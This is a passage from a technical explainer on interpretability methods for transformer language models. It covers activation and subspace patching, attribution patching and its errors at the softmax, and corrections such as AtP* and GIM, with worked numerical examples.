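A set's removal score is the proportion of the count effect that disappears when its outputs are all set to zero. Its recovery score measures how closely the effect reappears when the outputs are replaced with averages from prompts with the other count. The recovery score penalises overshooting, so if the original effect is 2.0, patches that produce 1.6 and 2.4 both score 0.8. Using both tests is sensible because zeroing outputs may just disrupt the model, while patching them can shift the answer even if other heads could have produced the effect without the patched ones.

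The selected sets removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols, compared with 2% to 7% for random sets from the same layers. Recovery scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. When all the Bs came first, a single head removed 91% of the effect.

Li and colleagues also patched the two routes through representative heads separately. In three of the four orderings, changing only what the head read and wrote gave recovery scores of 0.85 to 0.92, while changing only the attention weights gave 0.12 to 0.35. In the fourth, where the Cs came first, the scores were 0.61 and 0.72, so both routes mattered.

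Direct attribution predicted the effects of ablation and patching well but imperfectly. Across 500 sampled sets of heads for each ordering, the sum of the heads' direct contributions correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablation and at 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of patching. In a separate check on small groups of heads, adding another head lowered the combined removal and recovery score in 17% to 31% of cases, which a ranking of individual heads can't predict.

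The heads also affected accuracy on natural-language questions. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only symbolic prompts with "yes" and "no" as answers, then asked the model which of two states more reports supported. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads selected on the language task itself. This doesn't show whether the eight heads compare the evidence for the two states or only help produce "yes" and "no".

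### Replacing only part of an activation

Instead of a whole activation, researchers often replace only its component along one direction $d$ of length 1. If $h$ is the current activation and $h'$ the one from the other run, the patched activation is

$$h + \big(d^{\top}(h'-h)\big)\,d.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even if the model does not use that direction to represent the information. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and later components use only the second. The two prompts differ only in the first, with $h = (0, 0)$ and $h' = (2, 0)$. Replacing $h$ with $h'$ has no effect on the answer, because the second number stays at 0. Patching only along the diagonal $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(1, 1)$, which changes the second number and therefore the answer.

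Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. They found a real case in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes little to identifying the indirect object. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the counterfactual answer. Patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the MLP's whole activation raised it by 8%.

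Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such results could be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The patch does show something the network can do. Makelov and colleagues also consider the possibility that the activation contains two real signals that normally cancel. They find this implausible because their argument would then imply that a great many MLP layers contain such cancelling pairs. They also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments supported as a genuine representation of name position, so they do not object to subspace patching in general.

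In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare learned directions with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire residual stream at the same place and requires no training. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the model is approximately linear over the change. In the example above, the diagonal has an effect of +1 and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −1, so the whole activation has an effect of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

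Training can select such parts. At the last state before the output, DAS with its usual loss had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the loss to match the effect of whole-state patching, the median result was within 3% of that effect.

Much of DAS's excess effect over whole-state patching came from changes in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while holding all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run. Summed over 18,221 places in six small models, whole-state patching lost 10% of its effect and DAS lost 39%. The excess fell by 58%. Where whole-state patching had no significant effect, DAS lost 75% of its effect.

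One example uses a film review containing the word "cherished" as input to Qwen2.5-0.5B. Replacing the whole state at that word in layer 10 changed the answer 9% as much as replacing the entire review did. Patching a learned direction at the same place changed it 86% as much, but only 9% as much when the attention weights were frozen. This patch had made later heads attend to the word much more than they otherwise would.

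The figure of 0.90 shows that a strong effect from a learned direction can depend on a route the model hardly uses when the whole state changes. But the figure is a sum over many tasks and places, so it doesn't mean that attention weights rarely matter. For example, the S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing the name movers' attention weights.

### What an estimate can be right about

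Researchers often judge gradient estimates by their agreement with activation patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), for instance, uses activation patching as the ground truth for testing attribution patching in two robot-control models. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946 in one model but agreed less in the other.

Activation patching is ground truth in the sense that it gives the exact result of one experiment. The details that define the experiment include the prompts, the activation, its replacement, the run that receives it, the metric and any components held fixed. An accurate estimate of the effect of patching into the clean run can therefore disagree with the exact result of patching into the counterfactual run. Likewise, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note, attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a whole activation, so a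 learned direction with a larger effect does not show that the estimate was too low.

Exact patching doesn't establish what a component did in the original run. In the OR circuit, replacing A in the clean run has exactly zero effect, even if C was using A's output. An estimate that gave A a large effect would be wrong about the effect of replacing it, but would identify a component the model used.

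## How does a gradient estimate the effect of a replacement?

Activation patching gives the exact effect of a replacement, but each activation needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the replacements together. It assumes that the metric changes linearly as an activation moves from its clean value to its counterfactual value, so the gradient at the clean value can be used to predict the effect.

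### The first-order estimate

Take the clean run and treat the metric as a function of one activation $n$. Everything before $n$ stays fixed, and everything after it responds. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates this function by its value and slope at the clean activation:

$$m(\text{clean}\mid n\leftarrow n^{\text{cf}}) \approx m(\text{clean}) + (n^{\text{cf}}-n)^{\top}\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}.$$

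Subtracting $m(\text{clean})$ from both sides leaves the estimated effect:

$$\hat I(n) = (n^{\text{cf}}-n)^{\top}\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}.$$

For example, suppose a replacement changes an activation from (1, 2) to (0, 4), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3). The estimated effect is −1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.3) = −1.1. The gradient runs through all later heads and MLPs, so this estimates the total effect.

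Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the slopes for all activations in a single pass. It starts at the metric and works back through the layers, computing each activation's gradient from those already computed for the components that read it. Training uses these activation gradients to compute weight updates, while attribution patching multiplies each one by the change in its activation.

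The method therefore needs a forward pass on the counterfactual prompt for $n^{\text{cf}}$, a forward pass on the clean prompt for $n$, and a backward pass on the clean run for the gradients. After that, scoring a node takes one subtraction and one dot product.

In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each token of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much computation. For the 2.7 billion neuron nodes that Kramár and colleagues counted in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, the ratio is nearly 700 million. Nanda admits that these comparisons are somewhat unfair, since a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all tokens together, then patch only the important heads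 at individual tokens.

The method of averaging over prompt pairs can distort the scores even when the slopes are accurate. Kramár and colleagues define a node's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but they estimate it by averaging the absolute values of its estimated effects on individual pairs. If a head raises the metric by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the others, the definition gives 0 and the estimate gives 1. They chose this estimate so that opposite effects would not cancel out and hide a node.

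The other choice is the metric. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that the method fails with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence can't be negative and is zero in the unpatched run, so it is at its minimum there. All its gradients at that point are zero, and so are the estimates. The logit difference avoids this problem.

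### A gradient for each part of a head

A researcher can apply the estimate to a head's output or to any of the quantities that produce it. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, wrote out the gradients explicitly. Let $g_i = \partial m/\partial o_i$ be the gradient at the head's output, and let $b_{ij} = g_i^{\top}W_Ov_j$. The number $b_{ij}$ is how much the metric would rise per unit of extra attention from token $i$ to token $j$. The other gradients follow from the chain rule:

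| Node | Gradient of the metric |
|---|---|
| Head output $o_i$ | $g_i$ |
| Value $v_j$ | $\sum_{i\ge j} a_{ij}W_O^{\top}g_i$ |
| Attention weight $a_{ij}$ | $b_{ij}$ |
| Attention score $s_{ij}$ | $a_{ij}\big(b_{ij}-\sum_{r\le i} a_{ir}b_{ir}\big)$ |
| Query $q_i$ | $\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{j\le i}\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_{ij}}\,k_j$ |
| Key $k_j$ | $\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{i\ge j}\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_{ij}}\,q_i$ |

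The estimated effect of replacing a node is the gradient for that node multiplied by the change in the node. In a model whose heads share keys and values, the gradient for a shared key or value is the sum of the gradients from all the heads that use it.

The gradient for token $j$'s score depends on the difference between what the head would gain from that token and the average gain over all tokens, weighted by current attention. The estimated effect of raising all scores equally is therefore zero, which matches the actual effect.

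Katz and Wolf noticed that the score gradients form a triangular table like the attention weights, and that this table can be easier to read than the weights. They gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", which the model completed with "Florence". In the head with the largest gradients, most entries were close to zero, and the main exceptions corresponded to attending more to "Italy" and less to "France". The table shows which changes in attention would favour the answer, but estimating the effect of a particular counterfactual also requires the changes that actually occur.

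### Scores for individual tokens

The estimates for a head's output also divide exactly among source tokens. Token $j$'s share at destination $i$ is

$$\hat I_{ij} = g_i^{\top}W_O\big(a_{ij}^{\text{cf}}v_j^{\text{cf}}-a_{ij}v_j\big).$$

Adding these estimates over $j$ gives the estimate for the head's output at token $i$, and adding them over destination tokens gives a total for each source token. In the running example, the value vectors at the original "Alice" are the same on both prompts, so the estimate for name mover 9.9's contribution from that token is the change in its attention weight multiplied by $b_{ij}$.

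Unlike the shares in direct logit attribution, these scores describe the change between two prompts and include the effects of later components through the gradient.

Nanda points out that estimates also add up across the heads of one layer, but not across layers. For example, head 8.6 affects the answer partly by changing the output of head 9.9. The gradient for 8.6 already includes this effect, and part of the change in 9.9's output between the two prompts comes from 8.6, so adding the two estimates would count the effect twice.

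### The choice of node affects the error

Consider again the head with two source tokens, whose weights go from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.7) and whose projected values go from (2, −1) to (0.5, 1). Suppose that everything after the head is linear and that the metric changes by exactly as much as the head's direct contribution. The gradient for the values is then the clean weights, and the gradient for the weights is the clean values:

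| Replacement | Estimate at the clean end | Exact effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Values only | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Weights only | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Both, by adding the two estimates | −2.30 | −0.55 |
| Head output | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Scores only | −1.07 | −1.50 |

The estimates for the values and the weights are each exact when only that part is replaced. Their sum is far from the effect of replacing both, because it leaves out the interaction of +1.75. Estimating the effect of replacing the head's output avoids this error, because the forward passes have already multiplied the new weights by the new values. Any remaining error comes from the later layers.

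The last row has a different source of error. The score of the first token relative to the second falls from 1.39 to −0.85, a change of −2.23. In the clean run, the metric's slope with respect to this difference is 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.48, which gives an estimate of −1.07. The true effect is −1.50 because the softmax becomes steeper along the way. Estimates for queries and keys have the same problem, but an estimate for the attention weights avoids it by using the weights that the softmax produced in both runs.

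Splitting a head into more parts therefore gives more specific information, but the estimates may have larger errors. A researcher who wants to know whether a head matters should start with its output. To separate the effect of the head's attention pattern from that of its value vectors, the researcher should keep the interaction between them as a third term.

The estimate also depends on whether one computes the gradient at the clean or the counterfactual end. At the counterfactual end of the same example, the estimates for restoring the clean values and weights are −0.95 and −0.25. Together they give a fall of 1.20 in the metric, but restoring both raises it by 0.55. For the opposite change, from clean to counterfactual, the estimate becomes +1.20. Averaging this with the clean-end estimate of −2.30 gives −0.55, the true change. The average is exact because the only nonlinearity here is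 the product of a weight and a value. With a softmax or an MLP, it would generally have some error.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, computed the estimate at both ends of the replacement in models that process images and text. Their metric was the activation of a feature for a spatial relation, and their counterfactual replaced the image's embeddings with an average. The highest-scoring heads were largely the same at both ends. This agreement is reassuring but can't rule out a shared error, because if the metric changes slowly at both ends and steeply in the middle, both estimates will be small even though the effect is large.

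### Which estimates are accurate in practice?

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs of heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most whole layers, but the estimates were poor for the first MLP and for the entire residual stream at a token.

Normalisation is one reason the estimate fails on the residual stream. Making a vector longer doesn't change its normalised version, so the gradient is zero in the direction of that vector. One head's output is usually small and almost perpendicular to the rest of the residual stream, so normalisation hardly affects its estimate. Replacing the entire residual stream can change its direction and length so much that the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the effect. Nanda had expected estimates close to the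 output to be nearly perfect and was surprised that normalisation made them inaccurate.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tests head estimates in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, by comparing them with exact patching of single heads. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the estimated and exact effects follow a straight line, was 0.983. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the heads, was 0.60. The two methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 95% and their top 150 by 91%. The gap between the correlations is most likely because a few heads have large effects that dominate the Pearson correlation, while many have effects near zero, where small errors change the order. The estimates are therefore good for finding the important heads in this model, but less useful for ranking the rest.

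To estimate the full effect of a replacement, the gradient has to follow every route through the model. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) found that its own program had stopped the gradient at every layer, which cut the routes through later heads' queries, keys and values. The paper compared the estimates with the exact effects of patching each of its model's 1,600 heads for ten decisions. The correlation was 0.36 with the routes cut and 0.84 with them intact. The 20 heads ranked highest with the routes cut accounted for 48% of the effect of the true top 20, compared with 92% with the routes intact. The faulty version was close to a measure of direct effects. It gave one head in a middle layer a score of 0.05 instead of its actual 0.27, but kept two heads in the last layer in the correct order.

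Attribution patching can be inaccurate even when it is implemented correctly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found a correlation of only 0.089, not statistically significant, between estimated and exact effects for the layers of the robot-control model π0.5. When the altered instruction contained a different direction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of all the changes tested, but exact patching gave a negative one. The study replaced whole layers, which is a larger change than replacing one head. Size alone doesn't explain the failure, because the estimates were more reliable in the other robot-control model it tested. Results from one model are therefore weak evidence about another, and exact patching of a sample is the safest check.

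### Estimating connections

The same calculation can estimate the effect of an edge, the connection through which one component's output enters another. Consider the edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9. Imagine giving head 9.9 its own copy of the residual stream, $x^{q}$, which only its query reads. The estimate is

$$\hat I(8.6\to q^{9.9}) = \big(o_{8.6}^{\text{cf}}-o_{8.6}\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial m}{\partial x^{q}}.$$

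The gradient at $x^{q}$ is the gradient at the query multiplied by $W_Q^{\top}$ and adjusted for normalisation, so one backward pass also gives the gradients needed for every edge. With queries, keys and values counted separately, GPT-2 small has 28,512 edges from one head to another. Exact path patching would need a separate run for each edge, but each estimate needs only the dot product of the change at one end and the gradient at the other. If the normalisation scale is frozen, the estimates for all the edges into a query add up to the estimate for the query.

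Nanda's post applies this version to GPT-2 small. The strongest connections included several from the published circuit. Head 9.9 also had an unexpected effect on the queries of later heads, including the negative name movers. Nanda suggested that this could be part of how backup heads compensate for a missing name mover.

Syed and colleagues named the method edge attribution patching and used it to find circuits by keeping the edges with the highest absolute scores. They also did an early check of the estimates, comparing each edge's estimate with exact patching in a small model that completes the descriptions of a Python function's arguments.

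The estimates agreed only weakly with the exact effects, explaining 27% of their variance ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so the effects were on average about half as large as predicted. To see why, Syed and colleagues moved individual edges gradually from the clean activation to the counterfactual one. For the worst outliers, the metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off or fell. For example, if the metric changes by $4\lambda - 3\lambda^2$ at a fraction $\lambda$ of the way, the initial slope predicts a total change of 4, but the actual change is 1.

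The result is mainly of historical interest because it comes from 2023 and covers one task in one small model. It doesn't contradict the much better figures for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B because, unlike a head's output, an edge into a query or key passes through the softmax. The largest outlier was an edge into a head's key.

### Older gradient scores

The mathematics predates its use on language models. Kramár and colleagues credit the Taylor step to two papers from 2016 and 2017, by Figurnov and colleagues and by Molchanov and colleagues. Both groups were working on reducing the computation needed to run image-recognition networks. A network can safely skip a computation if removing it would hardly change the loss, and a gradient can estimate that change without the computation being removed.

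In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig applied the idea to attention heads in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They multiplied each head's output by the gradient of the loss, averaged the absolute values over many examples, and removed the heads with the lowest scores. This is attribution patching with a vector of zeros as the replacement:

$$(0-o)^{\top}\frac{\partial m}{\partial o} = -\,o^{\top}\frac{\partial m}{\partial o}.$$

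Researchers who study which parts of an input mattered call the same product gradient times input. It doesn't need a second prompt, but like zero ablation, it also counts what a head adds on every prompt.

Nanda describes a version that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. For the clean run of the two-token head, the scores are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. In GPT-2, this removed much of the clutter from attention patterns, because the weights on many heavily attended tokens had gradients close to zero. The scores also seemed to include heads that helped the model recognise that a name should come next, whose effect a matched counterfactual would have cancelled out.

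### Predicting the effect of forced attention

The gradient for an attention weight estimates what would happen if a head attended more to a given token. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used it to find heads that could help a model translate, in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. When a model translates "it" into German, for instance, the correct pronoun depends on the gender of a noun that may be in an earlier sentence. The researchers gave models several translations that differed in one word and counted how often they gave the correct one the highest probability.

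The exact experiment changes a head so that 99% of the attention from one chosen token, such as the pronoun, goes to another, such as the noun, and measures the change in accuracy. The other tokens share the remaining 1% in their original proportions. Testing every combination of head and token relation on one dataset would have taken 5,824 hours of GPU time for EuroLLM 9B, a multilingual language model. Using gradients to select the most promising 3% of combinations and testing only those took 175 hours.

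Maka and colleagues defined a loss that is positive only when a wrong translation is more probable than the right one. They computed its gradient at the attention weight in question, reversed the sign, and averaged the result over the dataset to get a score. Unlike attribution patching, this method doesn't multiply the gradient by the size of the change.

Across seven combinations of model and dataset, the Pearson correlation between the gradient scores and the changes in accuracy was only 0.05 to 0.42. Among the combinations of head and relation where forcing attention raised accuracy, it was 0.62 to 0.88, with Spearman correlations of 0.36 to 0.60. These higher figures are relevant to finding helpful heads, but a real search can't be limited to such cases in advance. Average attention predicted the changes in accuracy less well. For EuroLLM 1.7B with five sentences of context, its correlation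 with them was 0.05, compared with 0.28 for the gradient scores.

Maka and colleagues explain the difference between helpful and harmful cases by what the head stops attending to. If the metric responds linearly to the head's output, the exact effect of moving a weight from $a_{ij}$ to $C$ is

$$(C-a_{ij})\,\big(b_{ij}-\bar b_i\big),$$

where $\bar b_i$ is the average of $b_{ir}$ over the other tokens, weighted by their current attention. The gradient $b_{ij}$ leaves out both $C - a_{ij}$ and $\bar b_i$. In the two-token example, forcing the head onto the first token raises the metric by 0.57, and forcing it onto the second lowers it by 2.37. The gradients are 2 and −1, so they have the right signs but make the helpful change look larger than the harmful one. Most of the harm comes from withdrawing attention from the first token.

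The method did better on indirect object identification in EuroLLM 1.7B, where the correlations over all combinations were 0.67 (Pearson) and 0.69 (Spearman). The top 3% by gradient contained all 37 combinations that raised the logit difference by more than 0.60. The model was already right 99.9% of the time, so Maka and colleagues measured the logit difference instead of accuracy, and used a loss that follows it directly. This closer match between what the gradient predicts and what the experiment measures may explain part of the improvement.

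The effect of changing an attention weight was often nonlinear on single examples. For three heads, Maka and colleagues recomputed the gradients while forcing the attention weight to values from 0.01 to 0.99. The averages over the dataset rose or fell steadily, but many individual gradients moved up and down and changed sign. For such an example, the gradient at the original weight can predict that more attention will help, even though forcing the weight to 0.99 does harm. Averaging makes these errors matter less when choosing heads for a whole dataset, but it can't correct the explanation of a single translation.

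## Why do gradients fail at the softmax, and what repairs them?

Gradients are poor at estimating the effects of changes in where a head attends. When one token already has nearly all of a head's attention, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient predicts very little effect from changing the scores. The gradient also vanishes when a head reads the same information from two tokens, because either can substitute for the other. And when a change affects both factors of a product, such as a query and a key, the gradient can count it twice. Each of these errors has a known repair, but some repairs also change what the estimate measures.

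### A flat softmax

Suppose name mover 9.9 attends only to "Alice" and "Bob". On the clean prompt, the score at "Alice" is 6 higher than at "Bob", so "Alice" gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or 0.998. Replacing the query with the one from the counterfactual prompt changes the difference to −2 and lowers the weight by 0.88, to 0.119.

The slope of a weight $a$ with respect to the difference in scores is $a(1-a)$, which is only 0.0025 on the clean input. Multiplying this slope by the score difference's change of −8 gives a predicted fall of 0.02 in the weight. If full attention to "Alice" adds 2 to the logit difference and full attention to "Bob" subtracts 2, replacing the query lowers the logit difference by 3.51, but attribution patching estimates a drop of 0.08. Ranking queries by these estimates would therefore miss an important one.

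The slope at the counterfactual end is 0.105, which predicts a fall of 0.84. This is close to the true fall only because the softmax happens to be steeper there. If the difference went from 6 to −6, the weight would fall by 0.995, but the slope at either end would predict a fall of 0.03. Averaging the slopes at the two ends gives the exact change for a product of a weight and a value, but in the original example it predicts a fall of only 0.43.

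Tanyel and Ayvaz describe the same effect for a token that receives little attention. A small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the token's score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. "Bob" starts with a weight of 0.0025, so its score has to rise by about 6 relative to the score at "Alice" before the head attends to it much.

Saturation also occurs outside attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a function that rises by 0.993 as its input goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1. Any method that relies on the slope at a single point can fail in this way. Averaging slopes along a path reduces the problem, but the result then depends on the path and its starting point.

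### Recomputing the softmax exactly

Kramár and colleagues found many such errors in Pythia-12B. In one test, the model had to identify Spain as the country Barcelona is in, and the replacement activations came from a prompt about Beijing and China. Many queries and keys had large effects but low estimated ranks, often because replacing them changed the attention weights a lot. Missed nodes are worse than false alarms because a researcher can rule out false alarms by patching the highest-ranked nodes exactly, but finding a missed node means testing all the others.

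Their improved method, AtP*, calculates the attention weights that a new query or key would produce, and uses the gradient only for what happens after the softmax. For a query, it combines the counterfactual query with the clean keys and applies the softmax to get new weights $a_{ij}'$. The estimate is then

$$\hat I(q_i) = \sum_{j\le i}(a_{ij}'-a_{ij})\,b_{ij},$$

where $b_{ij}$ is again how much the metric would rise per unit of extra attention. In the example, this gives −0.88 × 2 + 0.88 × (−2), or −3.51 before rounding. The result is exact because everything after the weights is linear there.

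Keys take more work, since all later tokens can attend to a key and each key needs its own replacement. Recomputing a head's whole attention pattern for each of $T$ keys takes on the order of $T^3$ operations, or about a billion for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that a new key changes only one score for each destination token. The new weight on that key follows from the old weight and the change in score:

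$$\log\frac{a_{ij}'}{1-a_{ij}'} = \log\frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{ij}} + \Delta s_{ij}.$$

The other tokens keep their proportions. For example, if the weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and the largest score falls by 2, the first weight becomes 0.35. The other two tokens share the remaining 0.65 in the ratio of 3 to 1, which gives 0.49 and 0.16. The estimated effect through destination $i$ is

$$(a_{ij}'-a_{ij})\,(b_{ij}-\bar b_i),$$

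the same expression as for forcing a head's attention to a chosen level. Adding this up over all destinations gives the estimate for the key. The number of operations now grows with $T^2$, or about a million for 1,024 tokens.

The query correction takes about as much compute as the attention computation in an ordinary forward pass, and the key correction takes no more than that. A forward pass also includes the MLPs, so the two corrections together take less compute than two forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, so the total for all nodes is below six.

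In the Barcelona test, most of the improvement for attention nodes came from the query-key correction. AtP* also drops layers from the backward pass to keep opposite effects from cancelling. When the effects of attention nodes are averaged over many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend using the correction without dropping layers. They tested how well the method ranks nodes, not whether the estimated effects have the right size.

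The correction leaves two sources of error. First, it still approximates everything after the attention weights as linear, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of attribution patching's error to the response of later layers. Second, it applies only to the queries and keys themselves. S-inhibition head 8.6 affects the answer mainly by changing the name movers' queries, but the estimate for its output still uses a gradient that has passed through their flat softmax. Fixing this would require recomputing the softmax for the edge from head 8.6 to each query. Kramár and colleagues discuss how to extend AtP* to edges.

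### Two tokens with the same value

Raising one token's score raises its own weight and lowers all the others. For one destination token, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j}=a_j(1-a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j}=-a_ja_k \quad (k\neq j).$$

The gradient of the metric adds up these changes, each multiplied by what attention to that token is worth:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j)\,b_j-\sum_{k\neq j}a_ja_k\,b_k.$$

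Since the weights add up to one, $1-a_j$ is the sum of the other weights, so

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j} = a_j\sum_{k\neq j}a_k\,(b_j-b_k).$$

If token $j$ has nearly all the attention, the other weights $a_k$ are close to zero and so is the gradient, which is called saturation. The gradient is also zero if all the tokens that receive attention have the same value in the direction of interest, however the attention is divided among them. An equivalent formula in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) shows that a token whose value in that direction matches the head's average has zero gradient, even if the head attends to it strongly.

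*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a head that places weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the score of either of the first two tokens shifts its attention to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores leaves only the third token, and the output falls to 0. The gradient for each of the first two scores is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, although the gradient for each of those tokens' weights is 1.

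They call this attention self-repair. It has the structure of an OR circuit, and they compare it to a firing squad in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot. Stopping only one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither is responsible.

The softmax slope $a(1-a)$ is at its maximum at a weight of 0.5, so a flat softmax doesn't cause this zero. The estimate is also correct for a single replacement, because lowering only one of the two scores has no effect. Recomputing the softmax for a new key at one of these tokens would therefore also give zero.

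Adding the two gradients doesn't recover the joint effect either. Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Each of the first two scores then has a gradient of 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. The gradients sum to about 0.01, but removing both scores lowers the output by 0.99. The gradients are small because the two tokens together are saturated relative to the third. A counterfactual query can lower both scores at once, and AtP*'s query correction would capture this because it recomputes all of a head's weights together. Its key correction wouldn't, because it replaces one key at a time.

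Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They started from the most important 1% of attention weights and kept the cases where a head gave more than 1% of its attention to each of at least two tokens. They counted a case as self-repair if the values of $b$ for those tokens varied by less than 10% of their mean. Every input had such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These numbers depend on the cutoffs, but the researchers also tested the cases directly and found that removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately.

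### A softer softmax for the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes each softmax in the backward pass with the scores divided by a temperature of 2. This evens out the attention weights, so tokens that received almost no attention have more influence on the gradient.

In the example with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the softened weights are 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The formula gives 0.467 × 0.066 = 0.031 for each of the first two scores. Because the scores were divided by 2, the chain rule halves this to 0.015, about three times the ordinary gradient. Softening the weights also helps with saturation. For "Alice" and "Bob", it raises the predicted fall in attention from 0.02 to 0.18, which is still far below the true 0.88.

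The temperature of 2 is a rule of thumb. Edin and colleagues developed this step by trying different techniques, and chose the value from results for one model on two datasets. Much higher temperatures gave worse results. In their tests on self-repair cases, the softened gradient estimated the effect of removing both scores more accurately than the ordinary gradient did.

They also caution that the joint effect of changing several scores is causally different from the effect of changing one. The joint effect is appropriate only if the replacement under study would change several interacting scores. GIM always assumes that it would, because the number of routes grows exponentially with depth, which makes it difficult to work out which later scores an early component affects. If a replacement changes only one of two redundant scores, exact patching gives zero, but GIM can give a clearly nonzero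 estimate. This disagreement could mean that GIM has found a redundant mechanism or that it has overestimated the effect. Patching both tokens together would distinguish the two.

### Counting a change twice

An attention score is a product of a query and a key, and both can depend on the same activation. Edin and colleagues use single numbers to show the problem. Let $X=3$, with a query of $4X=12$ and a key of $5X=15$, so the score is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the score by 180. By the product rule, the gradient is

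$$\frac{\partial(4X\cdot 5X)}{\partial X}=4\times 15+12\times 5=120,$$

and multiplying it by the change in $X$ gives 360, twice the true effect. The gradient holds the key at 15 while the query falls to zero, then holds the query at 12 while the key falls to zero. Each calculation removes the entire product.

GIM therefore divides the gradient by 2 wherever the model multiplies queries with keys, attention weights with values, or, in many newer models, two factors inside each MLP. This gives each factor half the credit for the product. The rule comes from AttnLRP, a 2024 method by Achtibat and colleagues, who justified it with the Shapley value.

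Halving is exact in the example because the replacement is zero. If $X$ fell from 3 to 2 instead, the score would fall from 180 to 80, a change of 100. The ordinary gradient predicts 120 and the halved one predicts 60. In this example, halving helps only if the new value is below 1.5, half the original. Matched counterfactual prompts are meant to differ from the originals as little as possible, so many of the changes they produce may be too small for halving to help.

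Edin and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the rule. It assumes that both factors depend fully on the replaced component, but the residual stream is a sum of many components, and one of them may affect the query much more than the key. In the running example, the output of S-inhibition head 8.6 at the final "to" enters the name mover's query there but can't affect the key at "Alice", because "Alice" is an earlier token. If only the query depended on $X$ in the numerical example, the ordinary gradient would correctly give 180, and halving it would give 90.

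The rule also halves an effect once if it passes through a head's values, but twice if it passes through the queries or keys, first at the product of weights and values and then at the product of queries and keys. Effects that pass through many heads shrink at each one, while direct effects on the output don't shrink.

Despite these flaws, halving contributed most to GIM's results in a test on input tokens. Edin and colleagues replaced the highest-scored tokens and measured how much the output fell (comprehensiveness, where higher is better), then did the same for the lowest-scored tokens (sufficiency, where lower is better). They repeated this with each part of GIM left out, including a third part that holds the normalisation scales constant. These are the averages of their results over five models and six datasets:

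| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary softmax gradient | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Normalisation not held constant | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| No halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

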